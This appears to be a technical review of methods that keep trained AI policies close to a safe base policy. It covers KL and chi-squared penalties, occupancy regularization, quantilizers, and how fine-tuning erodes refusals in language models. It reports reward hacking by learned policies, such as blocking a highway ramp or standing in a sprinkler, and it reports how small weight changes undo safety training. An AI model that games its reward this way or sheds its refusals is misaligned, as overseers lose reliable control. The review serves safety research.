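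The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered, and that the designer can estimate its starting weight well enough to choose α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the first assumption infeasible in many settings. Someone must also be available to answer requests for help. Cohen et al. prove that these requests become rarer over time, but their bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

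In the toy example, the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses and α = 10^(−14). The bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 10^50, which is useless for a run of 32,768 steps. The imitator actually asked an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5 percent of steps, and no client left in 20 runs. The method can evidently work far better than its bound guarantees, at least on a problem this small.

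Nobody has yet built a faithful version of this remedy for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set of hypotheses with several separately trained models, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis. The remedy also limits what the system can achieve, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it may give up some superhuman performance. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people may reasonably reward curing malaria even if the cure involves steps they would never have taken themselves.

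Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, apply pessimism to the agent's expectations about reward rather than to the imitation. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and could lose much more. When its predicted reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

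The agent's own reward-maximising policy is never the first to cause a given simple event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the event's complexity in bits and C is a constant. Guarding against events ten bits more complex requires an L about 1,000 times as large, and the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in the same proportion. The agent is not computable, avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and has not been tested in experiments. It might also build a successor without the same restriction.

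### Tests of the penalty in practice

The protection a KL penalty gives depends partly on the errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large ones are not very rare, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement. For instance, raising a one-in-a-million response to 0.1 percent of episodes adds 0.0059 nats of divergence, and if the reward model overrates that response by 10,000, the average reward rises by 10. If the errors are *light-tailed* and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

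The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one reward model overrated. The base model gave the best of these a probability of about e^(−1340), so using it 1 percent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. A KL penalty is thus a strong defence against elaborate nonsense, but the penalty for silence, as in the teacher experiment, is much smaller.

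In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to score well with another model acting as judge. According to a stronger judge, KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar *reward hacking*, in which the policy scores well without doing the task well. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a targeted KL penalty was designed to preserve a reference persona, the character the model adopts in a given context. This penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent while keeping the gains in accuracy. The choice of what to preserve may therefore matter more than the strength of the penalty.

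*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. With that reward, the policy did better without a KL penalty than with one.

### How present training differs from the theory

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. Since then, some developers have dropped it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

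Others keep the penalty but update the base policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because the penalty had begun to prevent further progress. The total change from the original base policy then has no fixed limit. With a budget of 1.06 nats between replacements, an action taken in one in a million episodes can rise to 10 percent of episodes in the first period, 71 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. Without replacements, the same change would need a budget of 13.8 nats.

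| Assumption in the analysis by Cohen and colleagues | Present training |
|---|---|
| The base policy imitates people and may give small probabilities to things they never do | Holds for models trained to predict text |
| The reward is an imperfect measure of what people want | Holds |
| The imitator weighs every computable hypothesis | Idealised |
| The learner can find a policy with nearly maximal reward | Idealised, but closer to the truth as models improve |
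| One budget covers the system's whole lifetime | Rare, since developers usually apply a penalty to each response |
| The limit holds for the worst possible observations | Does not hold, since training averages over sampled prompts |

The last two differences make present practice weaker than the scheme that Cohen and colleagues criticise. The guarantee for actions with zero base probability also does not apply, because a standard language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability. Lim, Jeong and Lee describe the same problem for other control tasks in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026). Their method uses a KL penalty to keep a learner close to a policy that they assume never leaves a safe set, but they note that a policy fitted to purely safe data may still give unsafe states some probability.

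## Limiting how far the visited states may shift

Each action a robot or vehicle takes changes the state in which it takes the next one. A limit on how far each action may depart from the base policy's can therefore miss most of a correction's effect. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead limit how much the visited states may change. A later revision of their paper adds a lower bound on how well the resulting policy performs.

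### A small steering bias

Suppose a driver keeps a car near the centre of its lane. At each step the driver removes 1 percent of the car's distance x from the centre, and the steering adds a random wobble with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres:

x' = 0.99x + wobble

In the long run, x has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. If the edge of the road is at 90 centimetres, the car almost never leaves the road.

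Now a learned correction adds 1 centimetre to the right at every step. Each command looks ordinary, because the bias is half the standard deviation of the wobble, and the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.125 nats per step. But the car's average position moves to 1/0.01 = 100 centimetres, and the car is off the road about 76 percent of the time. The KL divergence between the two position distributions is about 25 nats, 199 times the divergence per action.

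For x' = ax + wobble, this ratio is (1 + a)/(1 − a). It is only 3 for the closed-loop factor a = 0.5 used in the small-gain section, so a base policy that corrects errors strongly also limits how far a biased correction can shift the states.

The sum of the divergences over a whole trip limits the harm, as it did for the tokens of a response, but it also rises when nothing dangerous happens. A correction that alternates between 1 centimetre right and 1 centimetre left adds the same 0.125 nats per step to the sum but moves the car's average position by only about half a centimetre.

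### The occupancy measure

A policy's *occupancy measure* gives the share of time it spends in each state and action. With the discount factor γ from the previous section, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of μ(s, a) times the reward for taking action a in state s. Two policies with similar occupancy measures therefore earn similar average rewards, even if the reward function is unknown. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' shares.

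Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing divergence between the policies' action probabilities gives no comparable guarantee. Their proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any scaling of the penalty. In their counterexample, the base policy has a probability of 1 − γ per step of leaving a good state for a permanently bad one, and the new policy doubles that probability. At γ = 0.99, the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the time spent there falls by a third. As γ approaches 1, the divergence approaches zero while the reduction in time stays at about a third.

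Penalties on actions and on occupancy coincide for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its answer does not affect the next prompt. They can differ for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools.

### A proxy that works where the base policy goes

Designers often cannot write down the *true reward*, the one they care about, so they train on a *proxy* they can calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

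In one of their examples, a learned policy controls some of the cars on a simulated highway. The proxy depends on average speed, and the true reward depends on average commuting time. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. But the policy learned to stop a car on the entry ramp, which kept the highway fast while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under the base policy did not reveal this failure.

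The definition makes the base policy the standard of comparison. That standard is lenient if the base policy is poor, because a policy that exploits the proxy but still beats the base policy does not count as reward hacking.

### Where the penalty comes from

Let Z be the true reward and Y the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The derivation has three steps:

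1. Split the proxy into rZ and a remainder, Y − rZ. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
2. Changing the policy can change the remainder's average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it changes by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, which is the new policy's average of (new share/base share), minus 1.
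3. The proxy gain g is therefore at most r times the true gain, plus √(1 − r²) · √χ².

Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)/r

with both gains in standard deviations. In the proxy's original units, with standard deviation σ, the designer should therefore maximise

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²

If r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations. A proxy gain of 0.45 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. A proxy gain of 0.25 guarantees only that the true reward falls by at most 0.06.

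A weakly correlated proxy makes the test very hard to pass. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so a policy has to achieve more than 60 percent of the largest possible gain for its amount of change at r = 0.8, and more than 95 percent at r = 0.3.

The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that exactly maximises the objective cannot earn less true reward than the base policy. However, it may not earn more. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which another policy would improve both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. The guarantee also concerns average reward, which can rise even if the system leaves its safe set more often.

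### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly in a large environment. The team's algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates their ratio with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell which policy produced a given state and action. Each round works as follows:

1. The program runs both policies and collects the states and actions they visit.
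2. It trains the discriminator on these samples. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = ln(new share/base share).
3. It averages e^d − 1 over the new policy's samples to estimate χ².
4. It subtracts a penalty proportional to (e^d − 1)/√χ² from the proxy reward, then updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The penalty rises sharply in states that the base policy rarely visits. To keep training stable, the team capped it and discarded the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when estimating χ². These measures affect the states that matter most for safety. In the pandemic simulation described below, the cap was 1.25 times the proxy's standard deviation, so the new policy could still gain by visiting a rare state with a high enough proxy reward. If a harmful state takes up 0.5 percent of the new policy's time and is 5,000 times as common as under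 the base policy, it adds 25 to χ², but the trimmed average can leave it out. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller barely changed the team's results, but these were average rewards, which would not reveal a rare harm.

### Results in five environments

Besides the highway, the team tested four tasks:

- In a pandemic simulation, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out political costs.
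- In a simulation of diabetes, the policy gave insulin, and the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- A chatbot learned from a small reward model, while a much larger one stood in for the true reward.
- A robot in a small grid world watered tomatoes, but the proxy also gave a high reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered.

The base policies for traffic, the pandemic and glucose imitated existing controllers or strategies. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

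| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
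| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy helps most clearly in glucose monitoring. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the actions, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions did not improve on the base policy, while the best occupancy penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, penalising actions again brought no real improvement (the difference between −12.20 and −12.26 is within the noise), and the best occupancy penalty closed about a fifth of the gap. In traffic, penalising actions already worked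 well, and whether the occupancy penalty covered states alone or states with actions mattered more than whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy.

Chi-squared usually matched or beat KL, though KL on states gave the best pandemic result. For the chatbot, the main difference was reliability. A language model judge preferred the chi-squared chatbots' answers to the base model's in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons, depending on the run. With KL, the range was 12 to 54 percent because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

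Choosing the penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. In traffic, using a quarter of the best strength for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions lowered the reward from −1.15 to −54.35 thousand. Too strong a penalty could also do harm. In glucose monitoring, a coefficient equal to σ, which is at least as strict as the theorem requires for any r, gave a median reward of −113.3 thousand, well below that of the base policy. An exact solution could not do worse than the base policy on the theorem's discounted reward, so the low reward probably came from errors in the estimated divergence or in training.

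### One rare harm under different limits

Suppose the base policy spends a small fraction p of its time in a harmful state, such as one millionth. Raising that fraction to q requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)) from the base policy's distribution over visited states.

| Share of time in the harmful state | Chi-squared divergence required | Ratio to the base policy's share |
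|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00008 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Making the harm occur a tenth of the time requires a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000, but a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats. A chi-squared limit is therefore far better at preventing a rare harm from becoming common. It is less effective at keeping the harm rare, since a limit of 1 still allows a thousandfold increase in the harm's frequency.

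A direct cap on the ratio does this better. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base policy's probabilities, so no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this bound with numbers. Choosing from the top tenth causes at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and choosing from the top hundredth causes at most 100 times. The bound holds for any harm, including one the designer never thought of, and no other rule with the same cap on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

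A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of a harm from one in a million under the base policy to at most one in 100,000. Its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is at most 9, but limiting only this divergence to 9 would let the probability rise to three in 1,000.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose harm occurs only if six successive choices each go a particular way, and each has a base probability of one in ten. The base probability of harm is then one in a million, but a 0.1-quantilizer that makes each choice separately could make the harm certain. If the designer applies the quantilizer to whole sequences of actions, the probability of harm is again at most one in 100,000, but the program must sample and evaluate whole plans. Another option is to cap the ratio of occupancy measures, which directly limits the time spent in each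 state.

Quantilizers are also a poor choice when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The base policy's large harms may be acceptable because equally large benefits balance them, but the quantilizer can multiply the harms by 10 without multiplying the benefits.

### The worst reward consistent with the correlation

A known correlation still leaves many possible true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst of them for each policy and train the policy that does best in that worst case. In standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

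r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

We can picture the change in occupancy as a vector of length √χ². Its component in the proxy's direction is the proxy gain g, and its perpendicular component has length √(χ² − g²). The true reward lies partly in the proxy's direction and partly in an unknown direction. In the worst case, the unknown part points directly opposite the perpendicular component of the change.

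In the earlier example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the new formula guarantees a true gain of 0.23 for a proxy gain of 0.45, instead of 0.19. Both formulas equal zero when g = √(1 − r²) · √χ², so the same policies are guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy under either formula. The new formula can still change which of these policies training selects.

In the team's tests, the new method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and was competitive on the true reward. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to identify which features a policy neglects. The variant did best when the worst-case reward used the features in the proxy, but its advantage shrank when the reward included features absent from its training.

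Both methods need a value for r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But the proxy's actual r may differ from the chosen value. With χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.3, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.10 at r = 0.9, but if the actual correlation is 0.5, the true reward can fall by 0.20. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε when a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, but checking this condition still requires reliable samples of the true reward.

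### States the base policy never visits

If the base policy never visits a state, the correlation contains no information about it, and the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. An exact chi-squared penalty, like an exact KL penalty, would rule such states out. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original ORPO visited such states anyway. They attribute this to the discriminator, which received too few training updates in each round to recognise the states as new. Training the discriminator more greatly reduced the visits.

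The team excluded trajectories that entered unvisited states from its worst-case reward calculations and reported separately how much time the policies spent in those states. The worst-case figures therefore leave out the cases in which the possible harm has no limit. The discriminator detected no unvisited states in the pandemic and glucose tests, but the team acknowledges that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

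Better training cannot make up for missing samples. Laidlaw and colleagues used about 3,000 to 100,000 steps per training round. Even 100,000 independent samples from the base policy have only about a 10 percent chance of including a state where that policy spends one millionth of its time, so the discriminator cannot distinguish such a state from one the policy never visits. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of samples. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error from this bound alone takes 10,000 times as many samples.

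Even with exact ratios, the limits can preserve only the safety that the base policy already has. If the base policy spends 1 percent of its time in a harmful state, capping the ratio at 10 allows up to 10 percent, and a chi-squared budget of 9 allows up to 31 percent. A base policy that never does anything harmful avoids this problem, but it may also never visit states that a better policy would visit, and the chi-squared penalty rules out those states along with the harmful ones.

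## Fine-tuning the weights of a safety-trained language model

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and other people then fine-tune many of these models on their own data, such as maths problems or medical questions. The base policy is the safety-trained model, and the correction is the change in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Capping a torque directly limits a force, but nobody knows in advance how a change in weights will alter a model's behaviour, so an engineer has to find something that could serve as gain and margin.

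### Alignment as feedback control

One proposal is to use feedback, as control engineers do. The developer would measure the model's drift at intervals during training and correct it while it was still small. Without feedback, a developer trains good behaviour into the model once and can only hope that it survives all later training.

Feedback control requires a definition of the target, a sensor, which could be a set of safety tests or an inspection of the model's internal activity, and an actuator, which could be further training. The measurements must arrive before the model has drifted too far. This is easier than in an aircraft because developers can pause training while they test. Feedback does not need an accurate model of how the system responds, since most systems respond roughly in proportion to small pushes near their target.

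The main objection is that language models may not respond this way. If a small change in weights can have a large and sudden effect, the tests may not detect a problem until the model has already stopped refusing. In small-gain terms, the gain from weights to behaviour might have no useful upper limit.

### A margin measured as distance

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a theorem with the form of a control margin. Their measure of lost safety is a gap, in nats, between the model's answers and ideal answers to a set of safety prompts. It equals KL(ideal ‖ model), averaged over the prompts. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of at most ε, then

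gap after fine-tuning ≤ gap before + Lε

Here L is the most that the gap can change per unit of distance in that neighbourhood. If the largest tolerable gap is G, the margin is (G − gap before)/L. For example, if the gap before is 0.02, G is 0.1 and L is 4, the weights may move by up to 0.02.

When the ideal answer is always a refusal, a gap of G nats means the model complies with at most 1 − e^(−G) of the requests, or 9.5 percent when G is 0.1. The model can still fail seriously on a few prompts when the gap is small, as with the average divergences in the section on KL penalties.

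Chen, Shen and colleagues assume that L exists but do not calculate it, so the theorem does not give a usable limit. Their experiment tests only the trend the theorem predicts. They trained Llama-2-7B on a general instruction-following dataset, treated this training as its alignment, and then fine-tuned the model with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. A stronger penalty preserved more of the earlier training, as predicted, but it limited learning of the new task more than mixing alignment examples into the fine-tuning data did. Because the dataset was not about refusals, the experiment provides little evidence about safety itself.

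### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how refusals change as a model's weights move away from their trained values. They took four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) and moved the weights step by step in random directions. They scaled each change to the size of the weights in the layer it affected, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth as large as those weights. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

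All four models kept refusing within a region around their original weights, which the team calls the *safety basin*. Refusals dropped almost like a step function at its edge, while scores on school and university exam questions changed more gradually. The basin's width differed between models, and it was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion version.

The safe region extended further in one direction than the other. Llama 2 still refused to write a guide to computer viruses after a change of 0.25 in one direction, but fluently began to write one after the same change in the opposite direction. At 0.5 either way, it produced gibberish. The team tested about 20 points between −0.5 and 0.5, so a drop in safety that looks instantaneous could be spread over a change of about 0.05. The difference hardly matters to a developer who tests at wider intervals.

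The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Peng and colleagues scored each model by its average refusal rate across the sampled region. Removing the default system prompt lowered an older Mistral model's score from 74 to 21. A margin measured with one system prompt may therefore not hold with another.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the models out of the basin very quickly. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models did not refuse.

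| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples | 100 harmful and 100 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| Vicuna | 2.5 | 89.2 | 96.7 | 1.3 |

Peng and colleagues found that adding safe examples kept the models in the basin, the region where refusals persist. This is more useful than their conclusion that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it there, which is nearly true by definition.

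### Why random directions are misleading

A random change to the weights has very little of its length in any particular direction. If safety depended on 100 directions out of 7 billion, an average random change would have only about 1/8,400 of its length in them. Training that changed the weights only along those directions could then do the same damage with a change thousands of times smaller. The width of the basin in random directions is therefore a typical margin, and a safety guarantee would have to be based on the smallest margin in any direction.

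In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions of weight change. The *alignment direction* runs from the model's weights before safety training to its weights after. The *harmful direction* is the direction that fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights. The table gives the largest change in each direction that left the model safe, in the paper's relative units.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
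|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues therefore describe the safe region as a narrow basin. A single limit on distance would have to equal the smallest tolerance in any direction, which for Gemma is at most 0.0046. That limit would also rule out larger changes in the alignment direction, which are safe at more than 60 times that size.

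They also report that harmful directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and treat everything perpendicular to it as potentially harmful. However, random directions are almost perpendicular to it too, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate sizeable random changes. Perpendicularity is therefore poor evidence that a change is dangerous.

Restricting the form of the change does not necessarily limit its effect. Many developers use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable *adapter*. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* is the number of independent directions it can use in a layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, while the layer itself has 16.8 million. Yet Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in *Model Organisms for Emergent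 Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-one adapter, trained on narrowly harmful data, can make a model misaligned on a broad range of unrelated questions. Rank is not a usable measure of authority because it limits the number of directions but not how far the weights move in them.

### How a harmless update can turn harmful

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, because training on maths problems should mostly miss them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that training starts in a harmless direction and then curves towards the ones safety depends on.

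They measure sensitivity with the *Fisher information matrix*, F, which describes how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts react to changes in its weights. For a small change Δ, the KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. Large eigenvalues of F mark the sensitive directions. The explanation rests on three conditions:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity*: a few directions account for almost all of the sensitivity, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
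2. *Initial orthogonality*: the first fine-tuning update has almost no component in those directions.
3. *Curvature coupling*: as the weights move, the update turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, weighted by sensitivity.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at 0. Safety depends only on b, and the harm is ½b². The fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, so gradient descent raises a at a rate of 1 + b and raises b at a rate of a. At the start b does not move at all, and the update looks perfectly safe. But after a short time t, a is about t. Since b rises at the rate a, it has reached about t²/2, and the harm is

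½(t²/2)² = t⁴/8

The term −ab causes b to grow, because it makes an increase in b more useful for the task as a grows. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. If the first update already had a substantial component in the sensitive direction, b would instead grow in proportion to t and the harm in proportion to t².

| Share of training completed | Share of final harm, t² growth | Share of final harm, t⁴ growth |
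|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If harm grows with the fourth power of training time, a safety test a tenth of the way through training would detect one ten-thousandth of the final harm, and a check of the first update would detect none.

### What the proof establishes

Springer and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the weights drift into the sensitive directions. At time t, the sensitivity-weighted drift is at least γt²/2 minus both a term proportional to t, from any initial overlap, and a remainder of order t³. The result applies only to a short period at the start of training, and only once the t² term has outgrown the term from the initial overlap.

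They then conclude that harm grows at least as fast as t⁴ and call the degradation "structurally inevitable". This second step has a gap, because the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ has an error of order |Δ|³. The weights move a distance roughly proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³, which for small t is larger than t⁴ and could cancel the harm.

The two-weight model shows that this can happen. Suppose safety depends on b − a²/2 instead of b, so the harm is ½(b − a²/2)². The Fisher matrix at the starting point is unchanged, and all three conditions still hold with the same values. But the safe region is now a curved valley, and the training path, with a near t and b near t²/2, runs almost exactly along its floor. The harm grows as t⁸. At t = 0.4 it is about 0.000005, compared with 0.0033 in the original model.

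The conditions therefore guarantee fourth-power harm only if the safe region bends differently from the training path. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but the result then requires γ to exceed a constant that reflects the rotation. The appendix does not remove the t³ error.

In June 2026, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, restated the theory more cautiously. They present the three conditions as sufficient for degradation and say that fixed protection based on the first update "can fail". This is easier to defend than the claim that degradation is inevitable, and it still means that a single check at the start of training is unreliable.

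### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compressed the weights to 4,096 dimensions, estimated the Fisher matrix of each part of the network from 100 safe answers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. This pattern may partly come from the method, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many the true matrix has.

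They calculated an *overlap score*, which measures how much of the finished weight change lies in sensitive directions, and compared it with harmfulness. They used this score instead of the curvature coupling, which they describe as requiring too much computation. To measure harmfulness, another language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. They did not test whether harm grows with t⁴.

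| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, adapter | Qwen, all weights | Llama, adapter | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School maths | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

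When the team trained all the weights, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. It missed a set of 100 ordinary-looking examples that other researchers selected for their tendency to break safety, and it did not clearly separate the datasets when the team trained adapters. The score is calculated from the finished weight change, so a developer can use it before running safety tests but not before fine-tuning.

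The paper also states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama adapters trained on summaries and school maths scored 1.10, just below the original model. School maths did far more damage to Qwen. The models differ, and the team also trained Qwen at twice Llama's learning rate, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the shape of the safe region.

Other measurements only partly fit the theory. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) confirms that a few directions dominate the safety Fisher matrix, but it also finds that alignment makes this matrix much smaller and flatter, and that harmless fine-tuning then sharpens it again in the last layers. If so, the sensitivity λ depends partly on the fine-tuning and is not a fixed property of the base policy, so a margin calculated before fine-tuning would be too generous.

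*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 general instructions. Early on, the model's drift in a danger-related direction rose from 0 to 6.0, while its safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0, so an early safety test would have understated the drift. The theory of Springer and colleagues predicts that drift starts slowly, but here it was rapid from the beginning, which looks more like a model crossing a basin towards its edge.

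A rival explanation that does not involve curvature is that models are elastic, an idea that *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on. On this view, a model learned its original behaviour from vastly more text than its safety training contained, so any further training lets it return towards that behaviour. If the weights retraced their path, harmful fine-tuning would move them against the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues found that it moved them almost perpendicular to that direction, so any return to the old behaviour must take a different route through the weights.

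### Projecting updates away from safety

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, find that safety gradients lie in a small set of directions and often oppose task gradients. Their method removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety. They prove a bound on the resulting safety drift and report that the method recovers nearly all of the original safety, even when the training data are adversarial.

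Whether such a method works depends on how often it updates its estimate of the sensitive directions. In the original two-weight model, removing b from every update keeps b at 0 and prevents all harm. The same projection increases the harm in the curved valley. Because a still grows with t while b stays at 0, the model climbs the side of the valley and the harm is t⁴/8, which at t = 0.4 is about 600 times the harm of ordinary training.

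Recalculating the safety gradient before every step avoids this. A step of length s then adds at most ½Ss² to the harm, where S is an upper bound on the curvature of the harm. With S = 2, a thousand steps of length 0.01 add at most 0.1. Ten thousand steps of length 0.001 cover the same distance and add at most 0.01. Zhang and colleagues can estimate the main safety direction from a single example, which should make frequent updates practical. However, this argument gives a guarantee only if S holds everywhere along the path and the safety gradient represents every kind of harmful request.

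Yang and colleagues' method, AsFT, is a softer version that penalizes the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. When the task was sorting news articles, the penalty cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 4.0 percent without reducing accuracy. When the task was school maths, the penalty cut the share sharply from 56.0 percent, but it was still 14.4 percent.

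### Correcting a finished adapter

Another option is to repair the adapter after training. SafeLoRA (2024) projects a layer's update onto directions associated with alignment if the update differs too much from its projection. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the suspect parts instead of removing them.

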